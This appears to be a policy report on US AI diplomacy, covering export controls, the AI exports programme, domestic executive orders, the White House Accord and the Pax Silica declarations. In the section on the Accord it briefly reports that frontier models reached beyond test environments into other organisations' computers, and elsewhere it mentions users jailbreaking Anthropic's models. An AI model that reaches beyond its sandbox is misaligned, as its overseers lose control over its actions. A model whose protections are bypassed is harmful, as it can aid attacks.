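# Could the United States Still Lead an International AI Coalition?

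## What would count as a US-led international AI coalition?

A US-led international AI coalition is a group of governments that coordinate their AI policy under American leadership. Whether one could still form depends on how much the members must coordinate. If cooperation on chips, minerals and data centres is enough, a coalition of sorts already exists in Pax Silica, the grouping on AI and supply-chain security that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It is less clear whether one could form if the members must also hold advanced AI to common safety rules, and it would be far harder if they must pay for advanced AI and govern it together.

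Evidence of one kind of cooperation is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a country can agree to buy American chips without agreeing on how to test the models that run on them. So it helps to separate three levels of cooperation and choose a sign of each that an outsider could observe.

Supply-chain cooperation means agreements on chips, minerals, energy, data centres and investment. To count, an agreement must be a signed text that sets out duties for the governments involved. For example, one government might agree to approve chip exports and the other to screen the buyers, and anyone could check a year later whether they had done so. A declaration that the signatories value secure supply chains does not count, nor does a contract between a chip company and a foreign data centre, because it binds no government.

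Joint safeguards are safety tests, security rules or limits that several governments apply together to advanced AI. A safeguard counts as joint here if several governments act on its result. Suppose testers in London find that a new American model gives real help to someone planning to attack a power grid. If Washington and London both hold up its release until the developer fixes the problem, the safeguard is joint. If London reports the finding but Washington lets the release go ahead, they have only exchanged information.

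A shared programme is a project to develop advanced AI that several governments fund and oversee. To qualify, the project needs a jointly funded training run (the long computation that produces a model) and an agreed rule about who decides what happens to the model. A state that hosts an American company's data centre, or whose sovereign wealth fund buys shares in an American developer, is only an investor unless it also has a say over the model.

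In a US-led coalition, the United States convenes the group, contributes the most and could probably end it by leaving. A worldwide treaty in which the United States was one signatory among many would not count, nor would separate export deals in which each customer dealt only with the United States.

Success at one level may or may not make the next easier. For example, governments could trade chips for decades without sharing a safety test.

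### The technology and the controls on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. A model can fall well behind the frontier within a year as newer ones are released, so any agreement that covers "frontier models" needs a way to keep its list up to date.

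Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, but sources differ on how capable it must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires performance that equals or surpasses that of humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most domains, and that may rapidly speed up the development of still stronger AI. Two governments could therefore sign a promise that takes effect "at AGI" and disagree by years about when AGI arrived.

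Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes in it the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them, which is why negotiations about AI often become negotiations about power supply. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A developer has to divide its compute among serving customers, building the next model and safety research. In a shared programme, the governments paying for it would have to agree on that division.

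Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They can be very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish their weights, creating what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Publication is irreversible, as Zelikow and colleagues stress, and users can easily remove the developer's built-in protections. In a coalition, whoever holds the weights would hold much of the power.

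Export controls are government rules on which countries and companies may buy or use a technology. In AI, they have mainly covered chips. The United States tightened its chip rules against China several times from 2022 onwards, then partly loosened them. President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips up to that level case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the new rule could let through as many as a million chips.

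In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as unprecedented. In a letter on 12 June, the department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no choice but to switch the models off for everyone. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks such measures. For those eighteen days, one American department controlled what every allied government and company could do with two of the world's most capable models.

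### Why governments might cooperate

Cost is the most obvious reason for a coalition. The research group Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion. Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed as much power as perhaps 250,000 households, and the cost and power needs of such systems had been doubling every year. Few governments could keep up with that alone. American companies can, at least so far, so cost should be a stronger argument for a coalition in Seoul or Paris than in Washington.

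For chips, however, the United States depends on others. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Zelikow and colleagues list six places that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. The United States cannot keep the best chips from a rival for long without the other five's help. The leading AI companies also rely on staff from many countries, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

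Security also matters, because a thief who copies the weights of a frontier model gets the product of the whole investment, and data centres are large, visible targets. Governments know more than companies do about vetting staff and catching spies. RAND researchers cited by Zelikow and colleagues judged that the strictest grade of protection for AI systems does not seem feasible without significant government help. Partners who share sensitive models have to trust each other's security as well as their own, since a thief can steal a model from whichever site is least protected.

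Governments may also want to check on one another. An ally that depends on American AI has reason to ask for test results and for some say before Washington cuts off its access, and the events of June 2026 must have strengthened that wish. The United States, in turn, has reason to check where its chips end up, which requires the cooperation of customs officers in other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an analysis of trade records that is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia.

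### What the United States holds

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including every likely coalition partner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China's own production will not close the gap soon. Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

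In 2025, American institutions released 50 of the AI models that Epoch AI classes as notable, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions 5, according to Stanford HAI. Britain, France and Canada had one each, so a coalition of American allies without the United States would have very little frontier AI to coordinate.

The American lead over China in model quality is much smaller than the lead in compute, and its size depends on who measures it and when. Stanford HAI put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. In July, China's Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a scale run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), at about a third of the cost per task. By September, American models held the top six places on a revised version of that scale, with Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first.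 Artificial Analysis ranked two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, as the leading open-weight models.

The US lead is a matter of months. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimates differ partly because CAISI's covers a single Chinese model, while Epoch AI's covers the strongest open models from any developer.

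The United States therefore has strong but uneven leverage. It can offer or withhold compute on a scale that nobody else can match, and its controls can reach beyond its borders because American law may cover chips made abroad with American designs or technology. But it cannot deprive an unwilling partner of capable AI, because that partner can download a Chinese model a few months behind the best. That makes access to older models a weak inducement to join a coalition, much weaker than access to the newest models and enough chips to run them for a whole economy.

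### The position at the end of 2024

By then, governments had spent a little over a year building institutions for AI safety. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. Sixteen companies promised at the same summit to publish how they assess risk and not to release models that exceeded their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

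Britain and the United States had gone furthest. Their institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding and begun jointly testing frontier models from three leading companies before release. This fell just short of joint safeguards, because the two governments had modest legal powers and nothing obliged both of them to act on a bad result. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had also made the US institute a hub for classified testing, but left its future to the incoming Trump administration.

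The United States acted alone on chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a tiered rule on AI exports that left close allies largely free to buy, capped imports by most other countries and continued to block exports to China. The rule was not supply-chain cooperation in the sense of an agreement with mutual obligations, because no ally had signed anything. The Trump administration later rescinded it.

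In December 2024, four Americans called for something more ambitious: Philip Zelikow, a historian and former State Department official; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; Eric Schmidt, who had run Google; and Jason Matheny, who headed RAND. They worried less about unsafe commercial products than about what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models, and about being surprised by a hostile state. They thought American confidence in a large lead was complacent, and they wanted the United States to start working with allies at once.

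Zelikow and colleagues proposed several groups of different sizes. The smallest would grow out of the British-American partnership and do the dangerous work of finding out what enemies could make AI do, if necessary by training models for their capacity to cause harm, and then devising countermeasures. Its members would be countries "ready, willing, and able", and they warned against simply adopting the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A wider suppliers' group could use the choke points in the chip supply chain. In one version they thought worth considering, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe AI with states that accepted safeguards at home, and use export controls for enforcement. A looser community of safety institutes would be open to China.

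The proposal favored a coalition over a global treaty for reasons that still have some force. Companies, not governments, control the technology. Universal controls on biological and chemical weapons have a discouraging record, and the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach even their first nuclear agreement. But the proposal also identified problems that could hinder a coalition, including American arms-export law, which tends to obstruct work across borders, and governments' unsettled relations with the companies they would depend on.

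The essay called for joint safeguards and some supply-chain cooperation around them, not a shared programme. It described its plan as a base camp for the climb to AGI, and said it was too soon to say whether governments should own, guide or sponsor that climb. The closest it came to a shared programme was the training of dangerous models for defence, which allies might well have had to pay for together.

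Others in Washington wanted an American effort to develop AGI to begin immediately. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from early 2025, recommended several parallel "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, with federal money, a site on a military installation near the capital and strict export controls on source code and hardware designs. Allies would be partners in security research and standards but would have no share in the programmes themselves.

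## Where is US policy on AI cooperation heading?

The Trump administration began by dismantling the AI policy it had inherited. In January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters, the president revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. In May the Commerce Department announced the end of the tiered chip rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Since then the administration has consistently tried to sell American AI to as many partners as it can, while refusing to let any international body govern the technology. But in 2026 it changed its view of the most capable models, and it now wants them checked, though only domestically and mostly voluntarily.

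### Chip licences after the tiered rule

The tiered rule annoyed many of the countries whose imports it capped. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later complained in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that it had put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier". But the rule also offered to roughly double a capped country's allowance if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The rule ended before anyone could test this offer, which was the closest the United States had come to setting standard terms for joining a coalition.

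The repeal left the controls of 2022 and 2023 in place. Under them, exporters can ship advanced chips to most close allies without a licence, but they need one for several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. The administration has since changed its policy on chip sales to China, but the inherited controls have stayed much as they were for everyone else. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found no major revision of them by late August 2026.

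So a country that needs licences has to negotiate its own terms. This lets Washington ask for more, and a favoured partner may get better terms than its old tier would have allowed. But no government can look up what it would receive for accepting a given set of security rules, which makes it harder to recruit several governments on the same terms.

### The Action Plan and the exports programme

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sets out the administration's general strategy on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The international part recommends exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and getting allies to match American export controls. It suggests tariffs as one way to put pressure on allies that sell what American companies may not. The plan treats allies as necessary customers and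 enforcers, but gives them no part in deciding what the controls should be.

By 27 August 2026, the government had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center. Work was under way on nine more, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. They found the weakest results where success depended on construction, money from Congress, coordination between agencies, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

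The programme to export complete American AI systems has had the same trouble. One of three executive orders that accompanied the plan directed the Commerce Department to set up the programme, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Each package must include hardware, data handling, models, security and applications. In principle, a health ministry that could not assemble these parts itself could buy them together from a group of American companies with an American government loan.

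Commerce took applications for the American AI Exports Program from April to June 2026 and received 78, three times its internal estimate. Officials were warning that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for the work, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. On 16 November Commerce selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. By then the program had become the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

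American commercial diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The chosen groups also get faster export-control reviews, priority help with foreign governments and priority referrals for federal financing. Selection does not bring an export contract, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) points out, so sixteen months after the order the programme had produced a list of packages to offer but no sales. According to MeriTalk, the Peace Corps had planned to send technology volunteers to buyer countries from autumn 2026, after the first sales. That timetable looks optimistic given that the consortia were selected in November.

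A catalogue entry does not bind any government, so the programme is not yet supply-chain cooperation. As of late August, the Wilson Center had found no public agreement with a partner country under the programme and no financing commitment tied to a package. On 30 November, Commerce opened a second route, for companies that have a specific foreign deal in mind and want to supply only the layers it requires. This should produce sales sooner, but it moves the programme further from government agreements and towards ordinary export promotion.

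### What the United States has rejected, and what it has left

Kratsios gave the fullest statement of the US position on international AI governance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that countries that joined such international efforts would get something purely symbolic or give up some of their self-determination.

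Kratsios objected to global bodies and centralised control, but he also invited the governments in the room to join the United States as partners, and nothing in the speech rules out an agreement among a dozen of them. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the new initiatives he announced. Most concern money and adoption: a World Bank fund, new lending programmes, the volunteers, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in the American packages. The exception is a plan for CAISI to help develop security standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Partner governments could later adopt such standards and turn them into joint safeguards, but Kratsios described the work as led by industry and gave other governments no part in it.

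The US withdrawals from international bodies are weaker evidence about its AI policy than they may seem. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the United States out of 66 organisations, most of which deal with climate, development, population or human rights. None of them works mainly on AI governance. The closest is probably the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online and has issued statements on AI. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, which publishes guidance on AI in medicine, and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The UNESCO withdrawal is more relevant to AI because the organisation's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but the recommendation is not binding and the administration had other disputes with UNESCO.

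The memorandum did not affect the OECD, which maintains the best-known intergovernmental principles on AI, or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. The administration has also supported multilateral texts about AI when it favours the subject. In September 2026 it hosted a G20 meeting in North Carolina that issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, factories and small businesses. The pattern is that the administration refuses to accept international authority over American AI but shows some willingness to sign statements in favour of using AI.

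### The turn towards oversight at home

Until the spring of 2026, domestic AI policy mostly consisted of removing rules. A December 2025 order set up a process for challenging state AI laws, and a month later the Justice Department formed a task force to fight them in court. Then the models themselves began to cause alarm. In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions whom the Wilson Center cites.

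Officials drafted an executive order on frontier models in May, but Trump pulled it, worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The version he signed on 2 June is milder. The government uses classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which models are "covered". It then gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

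Linklaters divides the order into three main components: better cyber defence for federal agencies, the voluntary framework for access to models, and prosecution of AI-enabled crime. None of them gives foreign governments a role. The nearest provision is for trusted partners, who get early access to models to help protect critical infrastructure. A Japanese bank or a French grid operator might qualify, but its government would have no right to request access.

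Ten days after the administration disclaimed mandatory licences, the Commerce Department imposed one through export law, cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's partners had reported ways of "jailbreaking" the system, or getting past its built-in protections. The administration was willing to make a US company shut out foreigners, including allies, even though it would not require US companies to submit models for testing.

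Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to a law-firm briefing by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). The result was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates of AI regulation asked the president to publish it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a list of dangerous capabilities would help an attacker. But allies cannot match their own rules to a framework they have not seen, so unless Washington has briefed them privately, the secrecy also obstructs joint safeguards.

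### The White House Accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers. Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, and on 29 September he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

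Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's short text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

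The published wording contains no provision on foreign governments. The audits are meant to give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, so a foreign ministry is included only if it is a customer. American agencies have no part in the audits either, and the administration has not secured the right to see the results, which makes it hard to share them with allies. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this reference vague and the whole arrangement industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

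The deadlines came on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House calls these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company writes its own. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have little to audit against at first, and a regulator in London or Tokyo could not assume that two clean reports meant the same thing. This may improve, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly on shared standards.

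The officials at that meeting belong to the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in early October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The director of national intelligence does deal with allied intelligence services daily, but the task force's known duties are domestic, and the headline that week was that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

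### The administration's reasons and the replies to them

Kratsios based his case on sovereignty, arguing that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". By local he evidently meant national, since the task force was then preparing to fight American states over their AI laws. He said a country is sovereign when it owns and uses the best technology available and controls its own data, and that a country falls behind if it tries to build every part at home. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the infrastructure American companies sell.

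This argument has some merit, because a country with a good data centre on its own soil has more options than one with only a seat at a UN dialogue. But in June 2026, owning a data centre would not have kept Anthropic's models running in it. Kratsios also recommended open models that a country can adapt for itself. These would solve the problem, since nobody can switch off a copy, but by September the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

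The administration offers exports as a benefit to other countries and also pursues them as a goal of its own. Kratsios told developing countries that they were falling behind and that American finance and expertise could help. He said that the United States wanted to work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards". According to the Wilson Center's summary, the Action Plan starts from a different premise, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the benefits for decades. Partners may be unsure which approach they are agreeing to.

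In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), who want the programme to succeed, urged the administration to use it for statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The November selection does little to ease that worry, since Salesforce, one of the chosen leaders, says its technology already supports government work in more than thirty countries. Federal help would make more difference where a sale would otherwise fail, or where Washington could get something from the buyer's government in exchange.

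The third reason is speed. "This is a race America has to win," David Fogel, a Commerce official, said of the exports programme, and Trump applied the same thinking to oversight when he pulled the May draft. The concern has some basis. If the American lead is between four and eight months, a 90-day government review equals three-eighths to three-quarters of it, and a 30-day review a third as much. But the loss in the race should be a good deal smaller than these fractions, because a developer can go on building its next model while a review delays the release of the current one.

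Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the June order an important step, Fortune reported. Its critics mostly objected that it was voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that companies could not be trusted to do the right thing unless someone made them, according to California Insider. The objection is even stronger for other governments. The accord showed that an American president can telephone six chief executives and expect some response, but a Dutch or Korean minister would need a rule to get one.

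### Which kinds of cooperation the policy allows

The administration favours supply-chain cooperation. Its strategy depends on foreign buyers and on allies that enforce chip controls, and it has enlisted diplomats, lenders and Pax Silica to help secure both. Its deal-by-deal approach may keep the cooperation shallow, but no one in the administration argues against cooperating.

US policy allows joint safeguards as long as they don't constrain American decisions. Kratsios's rejection of global governance does not extend to cooperation among a small group of allies, and CAISI has kept working with Britain's AI Security Institute, most recently on a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The domestic measures could also help. If allied regulators agreed to require the accord's audit reports before a model went on sale, and Washington agreed to act on the same findings, the group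 would have a joint safeguard without a new institution. But no US law or policy provides for this, and the administration has shown no sign of wanting to give up that much discretion.

No US policy text mentions a shared programme, so a later president would have nothing to repeal. But the administration's closest partnerships on advanced AI are with American companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security promotes agreements to put eight companies' systems on the military's classified networks. The administration proposes that other countries each own their AI infrastructure and govern it alone. A jointly funded model would require the United States to let other governments share in decisions about a frontier system, and the administration's actions since January 2025 point away from that.

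## What has Pax Silica committed its members to?

Pax Silica is the main forum for the supply-chain cooperation that the administration favours. Its members have signed three joint texts since December 2025, but none of the texts commits a government to anything specific enough for an outsider to check. The latest, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, comes closest because its ten signatories proposed working groups that could write such commitments. Most of the initiative's funding is also still at the planning stage.

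### From seven signatories to about 25

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding Declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, and *Pax Silica* (2026), Hudson Institute's notice for a talk Helberg gave in January, both list these seven governments.

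Other accounts list different founders. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven founders. Some writers probably mistook attending the launch for signing, or counted countries that joined later. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported early in 2026 that the Netherlands had still not signed.

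Qatar, the UAE and India joined in the first months of 2026. *Pax Silica* (Howell, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the initiative, also listed Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden as members by late May, bringing the total to fifteen.

Membership jumped at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Helberg told the Financial Times that it would reach 24 that week, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times. Press lists from the summit are shorter. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) has 21 names, including the European Union. It omits Chile and Panama, which Helberg had named, and Italy, which Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* counts as a member. Adding those three gives 24.

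By this count, nine members joined in June: the EU, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) also reported nine, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department had named ten. Greece may account for the difference, since Howell listed it as a member in May and Tao counted it among the June arrivals.

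ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. A figure of 27 circulated in November but remains unconfirmed. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the group as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Whether Taiwan is a member matters a good deal because the group is concerned with chips and TSMC is based there.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a statement on AI policy that is separate from Pax Silica membership. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* mistakenly gave that number as the size of the membership. Bahrain, for instance, signed the statement but does not appear on The National's list of members.

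### The three texts compared

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 10 |
| Subject | Supply chains, from minerals to software | Policies that favour AI growth | Protection of technology and infrastructure |
| Legal force | None | A statement of shared wishes | No binding export controls |
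| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody so far; five working groups proposed |
| AI safety | No shared tests | Opportunity ahead of restriction | Theft and disruption, not model behaviour |

The founding Declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, including energy, critical minerals, manufacturing and software. *Pax Silica*, a critical assessment from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that the Declaration refers to "countries of concern" without naming China, and finds its commitments to action vague. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which announced the EU's signature on 25 June, describes the commitment as working with global partners on AI and supply-chain security. According to Tao, the Commission also confirmed that the Declaration is a political statement with no legal force. If Kazakhstan signed a long contract to sell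 a critical mineral to a Chinese refiner, the other members could complain but would have no legal remedy.

The State Department has always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than about chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed this out in reply to some Indian commentators, who had first taken the group for a semiconductor club whose members could put pressure on outsiders by controlling choke points in the chip industry. The department meant AI as an industry, with its mines, factories and power stations. The founding Declaration left it to other forums to address the risks that a frontier model might pose once it is running.

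Helberg called the second text the Declaration on AI Opportunity, while Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces it under the title *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories only "express our desire" to pursue an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, so a country could sign it and still pass a strict AI law without breaking any promise. This is weaker than MLex's summary, which described the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

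Even so, the statement probably makes joint safeguards a little harder to achieve. Helberg said at the summit that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The word "primarily" leaves room for some restrictions. But a minister who proposed compulsory tests for frontier models could now expect American diplomats to cite the statement, which has more signatories than either of the other two texts. Washington has also treated those signatures as a sign of alignment. By August, the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose between the American coalition and China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

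### The San Francisco Declaration

The third text is more concrete. The seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed it on 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The department's release, carried by Targeted News Service, confirms that the United States and nine others signed, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names all ten. So fewer than half of Pax Silica's members have accepted its most demanding text.

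According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories said they want to protect two kinds of asset. The first is sensitive technology, including software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a large military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, meaning the ports, transport networks, energy systems, communications and digital platforms that AI supply chains depend on.

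Helberg argued that these should be protected jointly because the design technology, the manufacturing equipment and the port behind a single chip may all be in different countries. If a spy steals process data from a Japanese chemicals supplier, the theft may also harm the Korean factory that uses the chemicals and the American company that ordered the chips. The ten governments accepted this reasoning in general terms, affirming that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

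Pax Silica's signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and called for stronger enforcement of national policies. But they have not adopted a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export controls, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese-language report drawing on the Financial Times and Euronews. Because each member still sets its own controls, Japan and Qatar could protect quite different technologies, with different penalties, and both reasonably claim to be complying.

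Any firmer duties would have to come from the five working groups that the signatories proposed. These would deal with:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI technology.

The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". That description will be fair if the groups meet and agree on something, but for now they are proposals. The signatories also left open how they would carry out the commitments and how anyone could judge the results, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small site that follows federal agencies.

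The declaration deals with security, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. Its signatories were worried about theft, sabotage, hostile control and exposed data. A frontier model that helped its lawful users attack a power grid, or that escaped its developer's control, would be a different problem. The reported terms would not oblige the ten governments to test for it or respond together.

The definition of sensitive technology seems wide enough to include model weights, since they are software and their theft could give a hostile state a military advantage. Pax Silica would produce a joint safeguard if the fifth working group wrote a minimum standard for guarding weights and several governments refused to let a frontier model run in data centres that fell short of it. No government has publicly proposed this, but it would fit the declaration's purpose and would not require the administration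 to drop its objection to global governance.

### The four Europeans who were due to sign

US officials expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days of the San Francisco meeting. As far as public reports show, none of them had done so by early December. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine participants. Bureaucracy Times also counted ten nations on 3 December. This evidence is weak because both articles describe the original ceremony and could have missed a quiet signature later.

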